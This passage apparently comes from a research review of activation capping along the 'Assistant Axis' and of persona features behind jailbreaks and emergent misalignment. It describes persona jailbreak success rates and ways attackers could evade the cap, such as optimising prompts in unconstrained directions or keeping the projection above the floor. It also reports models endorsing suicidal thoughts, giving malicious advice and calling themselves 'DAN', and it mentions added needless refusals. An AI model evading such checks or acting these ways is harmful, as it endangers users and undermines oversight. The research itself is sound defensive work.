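| Qwen 3 32B | Consistently calls itself an AI | Mostly human characters with invented lives | More invented lives, with some mystical prose |

When Qwen was prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, its answer changed as it was steered further from the Assistant. Without steering, it said it was Qwen. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. With more steering, it called itself C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code.

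So the axis influences which character a model claims to be even when no harmful content is involved. This makes it less likely that steering reduced the harmful answers merely by suppressing dangerous content. But the test covers only what the model says about itself. A model that calls itself a lawyer from Chicago might not reason any differently about a contract.

The mystical voice appears at the far end of the axis whatever role the user has assigned, even though it was not in the prompts. This is perhaps because the axis points away from the average of several hundred characters and not towards any one of them. It may also help explain why steering away from the assistant adds so little to a jailbreak. Slight steering could help the model play the criminal it has been assigned, but stronger steering replaces the criminal with a mystical character who is less useful to an attacker.

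### Drift without an attack

Models also move along the axis when nobody is trying to jailbreak them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In coding conversations, the tested models stayed within the Assistant's range. They were nearly as stable in writing conversations, except that Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some of the users wanted a particular authorial voice. In conversations that resembled therapy, and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, all three tested models drifted well away from the Assistant, whichever of three models played the user.

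To find out what caused the drift, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the projection of the next response. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation ($R^2$) in where the response lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Projections were high after requests for specific tasks, technical explanations and practical instructions, and low after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

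Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. In the insider-trading conversation, ordinary questions brought Qwen back, which fits this well. However, the contrast between the two percentages is partly arithmetic, because a change is the difference between two positions and the latest message has no direct bearing on the earlier one. Even if each position depended only on the message just before it, and successive messages were unrelated, $R^2$ for the change would be half that for the position. Messages on the same subject would lower it further. The low $R^2$ for the change is therefore weak evidence that history doesn't matter, and the researchers note that each message depends on the conversation so far.

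The high figure matters more for jailbreaks. If the user's last message predicts most of the variation in the projection, much of what the projection measures could be the kind of text the user has asked for. This also makes it harder to detect jailbreaks from the projection alone, because a harmful request phrased as a practical how-to question might move the response towards the Assistant even as its content becomes more dangerous.

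### Comparisons the experiments leave out

Lu and colleagues do not report comparing steering along the axis with steering along random directions. A strong enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model and might make it lose track of an elaborate role-play prompt. The only alternative direction they tried was the first principal component of persona space, which is too close to the axis to serve as a control.

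*Many Are My Names* supplies part of the missing control. It steered models with SAE features, some of which made the model more like the Assistant, then repeated the procedure with 50 random directions at each layer, scaled to match real features. None of the random directions reproduced the Assistant-inducing effects. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of them fell into the study's category for indistinct effects, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Steering in an arbitrary direction is therefore unlikely to make a model more Assistant-like. It might still make a jailbreak fail in some other way, and this control did not involve jailbreaks. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* did include a random direction in its jailbreak experiment, which would settle the matter, but its text gives no harm rates for that direction.

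Lu and colleagues also don't report whether successful jailbreaks lowered the projection more than failed ones. Their success rates imply that each model resisted between about 130 and 380 of the 1,100 attacks, which is enough for a comparison. If the projection fell just as far when attacks failed, the movement would look like a side effect of giving the model a role, and something else would seem to determine whether it complied.

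The closest measurement covers only successful attacks. The study of different languages measured how far the answers its judge rated most harmful lay from the default Assistant along the English axis. In Italian and Vietnamese, the average distance was 12.7 units. The default Assistant and the average of the other roles are 23.2 units apart in English, so these answers had moved roughly half as far as a full change of role would move them. The comparison is loose, because it mixes languages and the harmful answers are on different topics from the answers that define the default. Without the same figure for failed attacks, we can't tell whether the distance was related to the attacks' success.

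Chowdhury and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, using a different measure. They took requests that the model refused in plain form and grouped them by whether the role-play prompt removed the refusal. At the tokens just before the response, they measured how strongly the activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, along the direction that separated them without role-play. Where they had both groups to compare, the distinction was weaker when the refusal had disappeared. A harmful answer can't have caused this difference, because the model hadn't yet written anything. But the measure doesn't track movement along the Assistant Axis, and a model could in principle show this change while remaining close to the Assistant.

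The same design would also help show whether any movement along the axis comes from the character in a prompt or from the instructions around it. Lu and colleagues could not distinguish the two because they tested the prompts from Shah and colleagues only as a whole. Nobody has yet combined Chowdhury and colleagues' part-by-part method with projections onto the axis.

Two further steering tests would be informative. Lu and colleagues report how steering away from the Assistant affects harmful answers only for prompts that already contained a jailbreak. Applying the same steering to a plainly harmful question, with no character in the prompt, would show whether moving away from the Assistant is enough to produce harmful answers. The example of the angel suggests it might not be. They also tested steering towards the Assistant only against persona jailbreaks. If it worked equally well against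 an optimised string of gibberish, which describes no character, its success against role-play would be much weaker evidence about personas.

Finally, steering adds the same amount to every activation, however far the jailbreak has moved it. It pushes activations that were already close to the Assistant past their normal position, and it may not bring those that have moved a long way all the way back. Activation capping instead reverses the movement itself, by raising the projection only where it has fallen too low and only as far as its normal range.

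## Activation capping: method, effect on harmful answers and cost

Anthropic warns in its summary of the research that constantly steering a model towards the Assistant could damage its capabilities. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a set minimum. They report that capping prevented more than half of the harmful answers to persona jailbreaks without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The evidence that it reduces harmful answers is considerably stronger than the evidence that it preserves the model's capabilities.

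### The update rule

At each capped layer, the rule replaces the activation $\mathbf{h}$ as follows:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}} - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum projection. Suppose $\tau = 5$. If an activation has a projection of 2, then $\min(2 - 5, 0) = -3$, and subtracting $-3\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ raises the projection by 3, to 5. If the projection is 7, then $\min(7 - 5, 0) = 0$ and the activation doesn't change. Despite its name, activation capping therefore sets a floor on the projection. Lu and colleagues point out that replacing min with max would set a ceiling instead.

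The rule changes only the activation's component along the axis. With an axis of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation of $(3, 1)$, the projection is 2.6. To raise it to 5, the rule adds $2.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which gives $(4.44, 2.92)$. The component along the perpendicular direction, $(-0.8, 0.6)$, stays at −1.8.

Constant steering with a strength of 3 would also raise a projection of 2 to 5. But it would push a projection of 7 further towards the Assistant, to 10, and raise a projection of −4 only to −1, still below the floor of 5. Capping would leave the 7 unchanged and raise the −4 to 5.

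Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, including those in the prompt, so the cap alters both how the model processes the character description and the answer it writes.

### Choosing the floor and the layers

Lu and colleagues chose the floor from the distribution of projections over 912,000 responses, which included the role-play responses they had used to find the axis, similar responses for character traits, and default Assistant responses. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving benchmark scores, and it was also close to the average projection of a default Assistant response.

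We would expect the Assistant's average to be near the top of the distribution, not a quarter of the way up, because the axis points towards the Assistant and most of the responses were to prompts for some other role or trait. Perhaps Lu and colleagues counted percentiles from the Assistant end. That would fit an appendix where they call a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th, since a floor at the bottom of the distribution would rarely take effect. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone would need to check this, because counting from the wrong end could put the floor far too low.

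A floor at the Assistant's average is fairly high. If ordinary Assistant responses are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the floor, and the cap will alter those too. The cap may therefore change many ordinary activations slightly, since one just below the floor needs only a small correction, although Anthropic describes capping as leaving most behaviour untouched. The floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* tested 30 languages besides English, and the English floor would alter the default Assistant in all of them.

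Lu and colleagues tried capping blocks of adjacent layers at many depths, using blocks of 4, 8 or 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama. The best choices were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

The researchers found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that the cap raises the projection only to the floor and leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged. Attention in later layers can still draw on the character's description, and the outputs of those layers can push the projection back down. Capping many consecutive layers raises it back to the floor each time.

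### Effect on persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 persona jailbreaks from the set they had used for steering. With the best settings, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%.

This is a relative reduction. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The same questions without a character produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore prevents most of the harmful answers that the jailbreaks add, but a capped model under attack still gives them much more often than an uncapped model does when it isn't attacked.

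Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Neither document explains the difference. Anthropic may have rounded down for general readers, or chosen a figure that holds for both models if the reduction was smaller in one of them. With a 50% reduction, 33% to 44% of the attacks would still work.

Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the answers prevented by capping became refusals and how many became harmless help. Their finding that models mostly redirected the question, with only a slight increase in refusals, comes from constant steering at a middle layer. The capped layers are deeper in the network, and the balance there could be different. The only direct evidence of this balance under capping is the insider-trading conversation with Qwen. When the researchers replayed it with the cap, Qwen still accepted the role of the information broker, but it steered the user towards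 ethical alternatives or refused outright.

The rate of harmful answers doesn't show how the remaining answers split between refusals and other harmless responses. Chowdhury and colleagues tested two versions of a role-play prompt and found almost identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but the model gave harmful help 50.5% of the time with one version and 65.8% with the other. The gap comes from answers that neither refused nor gave harmful help, so counting only refusals would miss it.

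Lu and colleagues also replayed three conversations in which a model had drifted without a jailbreak. In the first, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new kind of AI consciousness, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In the second, Qwen supported a user's withdrawal from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the third, Llama presented itself as a user's companion and eventually endorsed suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen was more measured about consciousness and nudged the first user towards healthier behaviour, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the Llama conversation to argue that character training alone may not prevent drift that builds up turn by turn.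 The three conversations illustrate the effect of capping but don't show how often it occurs, and Lu and colleagues also used the case studies to validate their choice of settings. The user's messages were fixed in advance, whereas a real user would have reacted to the new answers. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a public demonstration in which users can chat with the ordinary and capped versions of Llama side by side.

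### How well the benchmarks support the claim of no cost

Lu and colleagues tested for side effects using 541 problems from IFEval (following precise instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. They conclude that capping did not reduce performance and that some settings slightly improved it. The paper shows each model's scores in a chart but does not state the values.

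Activation capping may still reduce the models' capabilities slightly. Lu and colleagues compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Small differences are also hard to measure. In a related experiment, running the models with a different software library was enough to lower scores by 2% to 3%.

The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings and measured their effects on the same prompts, since they describe no separate set for the final test. This is a minor problem for the reduction in harm. With 1,100 prompts, the sampling error on a harm rate of 30% is about three percentage points either way, while the reported fall is around 40 to 50 points. It is a bigger problem for a claim that capping barely lowers performance. If twenty settings each truly lowered performance by one point, and the measurements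 had independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking setting would show an average gain of about 0.9 points. Picking the best of many settings could therefore hide a small loss and account for some of the slight improvements.

The four benchmarks don't test several abilities that capping seems especially likely to affect, including legitimate role-play and fiction writing. The axis is defined by the difference between the Assistant and other characters, so a cap strong enough to weaken a criminal character might also weaken a villain in a game or a historical figure in a history lesson. Lu and colleagues also found that requests for a particular authorial voice lowered the projection onto the axis, so the cap would intervene on some ordinary creative work. The benchmarks don't measure whether the resulting prose would be duller.

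They didn't measure needless refusal either. A capped model could keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge but refuse more often to answer harmless questions about, say, medicines or computer security.

The benchmarks also leave a gap on long tasks, because they mostly call for short answers, whereas a coding agent may produce many thousands of tokens, with the cap acting on each one. Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations of up to 15 turns stayed close to the Assistant, which suggests that the cap would rarely make large corrections there. But *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of much longer coding sessions, found substantial persona drift in some of the 23 models it tested. It measured drift in the models' behaviour, not their activations, and used transcripts that the models had not produced themselves. A single reminder in the prompt largely restored the usual Assistant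 style, which makes it a simple alternative to capping. In one set of formatting tests, however, the reminder worked no better than a similarly structured text that did not mention a persona.

### Other methods that use a threshold

A comparison on one of the same models shows how much the side effects can vary. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They compared constant steering with two methods that, like capping, change only activations whose projection is below a threshold $m$.

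Their target method moves every such activation to the same fixed value. Their mirror method moves an activation with projection $\rho$ by an amount that depends on how far below the threshold it started:

$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ reflects the projection to the same distance on the other side of the threshold. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ moves it exactly to the threshold, which is capping. To restore honesty, Herbster and colleagues intervened much more strongly, using $\alpha = 4$ for the mirror method and setting the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. This greater strength may be why they could intervene at a single layer, while capping needed at least several.

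The table gives their results for Llama. The honesty score runs from 0 to 100, and the model scored 93 with an honest system prompt. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, preceded the MMLU Pro benchmark that Lu and colleagues used.

| Method | Honesty under a dishonest prompt | MMLU with honesty steering | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
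| Constant steering | 75 | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

With honesty steering, the target method lost about 16 points on MMLU, even more than constant steering did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the threshold. In Llama, many tokens from ordinary test questions had projections near or below it, so the method kept correcting text unrelated to honesty. They did not see this problem in Qwen.

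The size of the correction probably matters too. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an ordinary token has a projection of 4.9. Capping adds 0.1, and the mirror method with $\alpha = 4$ adds 0.8. If the target is 20, the target method adds 15.1. All three methods would leave a token at 5.1 unchanged, so the target method can treat two tokens with nearly equal projections very differently.

Many ordinary activations probably fall below the floor that Lu and colleagues set, but the rule barely moves those close to it, which makes their finding of no performance loss more believable. The finding may not carry over to another direction or model, because any loss depends on where activations from ordinary text lie relative to the floor.

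Herbster and colleagues made three other measurements that are missing for capping. Over ten-turn conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% under constant steering towards compassion, but stayed stable under the mirror method. Honesty under the target method was 77 when they steered every token and 42 when they steered only the response, perhaps because steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. If the same is true of persona jailbreaks, much of capping's effect could come from changing how the model reads the description of the character. Steering added negligible computation, and steering one layer caused no measurable slowdown.

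Researchers can also choose a threshold by comparing activations from two kinds of output. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used a cap to keep models writing coherent English while they described a behaviour instead of acting it out. It recorded activations in both situations and set a floor on cosine similarity, rather than projection, midway between the tails of the two distributions. For persona jailbreaks, the equivalent floor would lie between activations from successful attacks and those from ordinary answers. Counting legitimate role-play as ordinary would make the cap less likely to suppress it.

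### An independent test and a trained alternative

No one has published an independent replication of Lu and colleagues' reduction in jailbreaks. The closest work tests their Qwen cap on a different problem. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that described AI users as mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. All the fine-tuned models moved away from the Assistant on the axis, and the one trained on documents about exploitative users moved furthest. That model also showed less trust in a game where a player can send up to $10 to a partner and hope for a return. It sent $4.01 on average, compared with $5.78 for the model trained on documents about helpful users.

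Capping did not bring the two models closer together, which it should have done if the movement along the axis had caused the distrust. The amounts became $3.29 and $5.55, widening the gap from $1.77 to $2.26. The models' beliefs about users did not change either. Fine-tuning, unlike a jailbreak, alters the weights, so this result is weak evidence of how well capping works against role-play. It does show that a model can move away from the Assistant and behave worse without the movement causing the worse behaviour, and that a cap won't necessarily fix behaviour that has changed along with the projection.

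A trained defence could learn for itself which activations need correcting and how. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that followed a written set of principles, and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. They trained a small add-on to the model on each collection, then subtracted the effect of the second from the first to isolate the part to do with values. In one version, the add-on changes activations by the rule

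$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\max(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b,\; 0)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Capping is a special case of this, with $\mathbf{v}$ as the unit-length Assistant Axis, $\mathbf{w} = -\mathbf{v}$, $b = \tau$ and $\alpha = 1$. The trained version can learn separate directions for detecting a problem and correcting it, whereas a cap uses the same direction for both.

The add-ons raised the rate of successful defence against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model than the ones Lu and colleagues capped. The add-ons' training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare their method with capping, so it isn't clear which works better.

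They tested for a broader range of side effects, though, and found some that Lu and colleagues could have missed. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, but performance on coding and on using software tools fell, and needless refusals increased by 10 to 18 percentage points. Had they tested only knowledge and mathematics, they might have concluded that the defence had almost no side effects. Capping may not have the same side effects, but the benchmarks that Lu and colleagues chose can't rule them out.

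### Attackers who adapt to the cap

Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on jailbreaks that Shah and colleagues wrote years before the method existed, so the test measures how well capping stops attackers who don't know about it. No published test covers attackers who adapt to the cap.

A quarter to a third of jailbreaks still work, so an attacker could try several characters until one succeeds. A more sophisticated attacker could look for prompts that produce harmful answers while keeping the projection above the floor. This might not be difficult, because requests for practical instructions tend to raise the projection.

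Attackers with access to the weights could optimise a prompt directly against the capped model. When an activation is below the floor, the cap fixes its projection at $\tau$, so small changes along the axis no longer affect what the next layer receives. Changes in every other direction still get through. The cap thus removes one direction out of several thousand at each capped layer, and the attacker can search the rest. (Someone who controls the software that runs the model could simply turn the cap off.)

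*AlphaSteer* (2025) tested a related defence that learns when to steer a model towards refusal. The attacker had full access to the method and used an optimised string of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 95.5% of these attacks with the defence, 79.5% with a constant push towards refusal and 57.5% with no defence. The attacker had only 200 optimisation steps, so a longer search might have done better.

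*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested a defence that more closely resembles capping. In a model that accepts images, the defence removes the activations' projection onto a jailbreak direction whenever that projection exceeds a threshold. Attackers who knew the directions and the threshold optimised an image to produce harmful answers while keeping the projection below the threshold. They succeeded at most 14% of the time, compared with 12% for attackers who did not know about the defence. This is encouraging, but the test used 100 examples and one older model, and the direction came from jailbreaks rather than from a contrast between characters.

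*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a demanding version of such a test for a steering defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Its strongest attacker knows the exact steering vector and strength, and can optimise its attacks against the defended model. Lu and colleagues have released their code, and the Qwen axis and cap are public, so other researchers could already run an equivalent test on capping.

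## Internal features for harmful characters and for the assistant

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not which character it has moved towards. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant. Other researchers have looked for directions specific to harmful characters and for features of the Assistant. Most of them were studying fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

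### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code, when the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

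To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model as it read pretraining text. They ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and steered with each of the top 1,000. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, ranked tenth. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

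In pretraining text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations with chatbots, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had described as offensive. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether it activates on persona jailbreaks specifically. They took 15,000 prompts from a public collection of real-world jailbreaks and 15,000 benign instructions. A grader model, o3-mini, picked out the prompts that told a model to adopt a transgressive persona and described that persona in detail. They scored each prompt by the feature's highest activation on any token.

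The researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three persona jailbreaks score 9, 7 and 3, and three other prompts score 5, 2 and 1. The persona jailbreak scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

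The toxic persona feature separated persona jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second comparison is more informative because a feature could do well on the first by detecting any of the many ways persona jailbreaks differ from ordinary instructions, such as their forbidden topics or attempts to override the rules. Other jailbreaks share many of these properties. For example, they may ask for the same dangerous material under the pretext of historical research. The AUROC of 0.93 therefore suggests that the feature responds to something about the character.

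The feature could still be responding to something simpler. The prompts that described a persona in detail were probably longer than the rest, and a longer prompt has more tokens on which the feature could peak. Wang and colleagues don't describe correcting for length. A description of a transgressive character is also likely to contain the kind of offensive language that activates the feature anyway. The test covers only the prompts, so it doesn't show whether jailbreaks that activated the feature more strongly were more likely to succeed.

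Even with an AUROC of 0.96, the feature could miss many persona jailbreaks if the threshold were set to keep false alarms rare. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts would catch only about 56% of persona jailbreaks.

Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why training on bad advice should strengthen this feature. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the training answers more likely. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made the bad advice in every one of their incorrect-advice datasets more likely, and the good advice in almost all the other datasets less likely. Strengthening a character already in the model is therefore an easy way to fit the data, but the model also takes on that character's other habits.

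In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, to give bad advice. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a character other than ChatGPT. Some of the names it used, such as "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), come from well-known persona jailbreaks, although the prompts contained no jailbreak.

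However, the toxic persona feature can be more active than usual without any visible change in behaviour. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature's activation rose substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Higher activation during a jailbreak would therefore not be enough to show that the model was answering as the toxic character.

### A feature for the default Assistant

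OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, uses the same SAE. It covers the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of those that mattered most related to answering questions or giving advice. OpenAI calls the one whose activation fell furthest the assistant persona feature.

Several observations support the name. In web text, the feature is most active on instructional and explanatory writing. In a chat, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the SAE. It is also slightly active on the name "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on the word "you" in the user's message. Steering towards it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and steering away from it makes them abstract and whimsical.

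Restoring this feature undid the effects of the harmful fine-tuning. Steering with it at every token brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. Steering with other features from the same list could also reduce misalignment, but it made the models less coherent.

Suppressing these assistant features in the original GPT-4o mostly did not make it misaligned, which suggests that misalignment is more than the absence of the Assistant. Many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour had only a limited ability to remove it, whereas the misaligned persona features could do both. OpenAI describes the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

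A toy rule shows how such an asymmetry could arise. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its driver feature is more active than its protective feature. In the original model, the driver feature is at 0 and the protective feature is at 3. Cutting the protective feature to 0 doesn't make the model misbehave, because the driver feature still isn't more active. After harmful fine-tuning, the driver feature is at 4 and the protective feature is at 1, so the model misbehaves. Raising the protective feature to 5 stops the misbehavior.

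Suppressing the Assistant also doesn't determine what replaces it. A model can stop sounding like a helpful chatbot in many ways, and most of them, such as whimsy, are harmless. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, they similarly found that this produced mystical prose more readily than extra harmful answers.

OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. But the follow-up doesn't test whether a persona jailbreak lowers the assistant persona feature, or whether restoring the feature would make the jailbreak fail.

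### A jailbreak persona in Gemma 3

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. They fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and the other on good answers in the same field, so that comparing the copies would cancel out changes due to the subject. Most of the features that differed had no obvious connection with safety. Of the rest, harmful fine-tuning raised those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

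The clearest case was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that Vetter and colleagues label "Harmful Jailbreak Persona". It is active on prompts meant to turn an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. When they steered an aligned version of the model towards this feature, 62% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on harmful data. The steered model still spoke as a kind of assistant, calling itself a harmful one and proposing cruel plans, although it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical.

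As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models (all but Gemma 3) with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that had risen most during harmful fine-tuning. At the best strength for each feature, the average misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features selected by meaning. But across all four models, only 25 of the 126 features selected by meaning produced coherent misalignment, so a feature's label doesn't reliably predict what it does.

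Vetter and colleagues also found evidence for protective features. In a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, restoring a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. But in Gemma 2 9B, restoring a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Other habits of careful writing may therefore be enough to restore good behaviour, without anything specific to the Assistant's identity.

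To find the source of the harmful features, the researchers searched a million web documents as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. The Gemma 3 feature was most active on texts about villainous characters. Fine-tuning on such documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, using the documents as inspiration, worked better: misalignment reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. With the same training settings, pairs inspired by random documents reached only 4.0%, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format.

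Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect the assistant role to a character the model has already learned, rather than teach it a new one. A web page about a villain gives the model another villain to describe, while a question followed by a villainous answer gives it an example of an assistant talking like a villain. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or some other property of text written by a language model makes the difference.

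### Persona vectors and an evil character

With an SAE, researchers have to search a large dictionary for a relevant feature. To build a persona vector, they start from a written description of a trait such as evil. They then subtract the mean activations for answers that avoid the trait from the mean activations for answers that show it, as Lu and colleagues did to find their trait vectors. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, a judge model first scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that pass on both.

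The method requires the model to play the character first, and a well-trained model may refuse. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, had this problem when extracting vectors for 53 traits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no evil answers to average. They took an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original, which then showed the evil behaviour. The steered model still sometimes refused, and those refusals appeared in its written reasoning. The original model therefore had a usable direction for evil, even though it refused to write the examples needed to find it.

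Post-training can also weaken a character without removing it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that training the OLMo-3 models to imitate example conversations did not reduce the effect of the evil vector, but later training them to prefer better answers over worse ones partly reduced it.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* connects the evil vector with jailbreaks, but only in models that had already learned an evil character. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers that GPT-5 had written in the voice of an evil assistant, then tried jailbreaks that framed harmful requests to suit this character. Unlike the usual persona jailbreaks, these don't tell the model to play a role. The attacks succeeded 1% of the time on the unmodified Llama and never on the unmodified Qwen. After the fine-tuning, they succeeded 76% of the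 time on Llama and 81% on Qwen.

The researchers projected the average activation of each of the fine-tuned Qwen's responses onto the evil vector. The projection was high when a jailbreak succeeded and near its baseline when a direct harmful request failed. They also trained a version that behaved badly only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. In that version, projections were high for successful jailbreaks with the trigger but not for failed requests without it. They conclude that these jailbreaks activate the character the model learned.

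The successful and failed requests differed in wording, so the projection may have been high because of how the researchers framed the request rather than because the jailbreak succeeded. Failed attempts with the same framing would have been a better comparison. The projection is also computed from the response, so a high value could be a by-product of the harmful answer, as in the insider-trading conversation. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

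The results for other characters raise a further doubt. Under matching jailbreaks, models fine-tuned to be sycophantic gave harmful help 45% to 56% of the time, and models fine-tuned to make things up 72% to 81% of the time. Inventing facts has no obvious connection to helping criminals, yet the models trained to do it were almost as vulnerable as the evil one. Perhaps fine-tuning on bad answers of any kind weakens a model's safety training, in which case these attacks can work without an evil character.

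### What a role-played character keeps from the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* provides evidence that the Assistant's features often remain active when a model plays someone else, at least in harmless role-play. The idea that a jailbreak replaces one character with another suggests that they should disappear. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B thousands of emotional messages from users. The model replied as itself or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. In a third condition, it wrote stories about characters who expressed emotions. The researchers recorded SAE features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I".

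The researchers filtered out features that were rare, equally common in every condition or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt. They then steered with the rest to see what each one did. Some made any speaker more like the Assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning that it was an AI. Others distinguished a detached narrator from a speaker immersed in a part, a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often some of these features were active.

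| Feature | Default Assistant | Role-played personas | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's behavioural traits, average (Gemma) | 82% | 57% | 2% or less |
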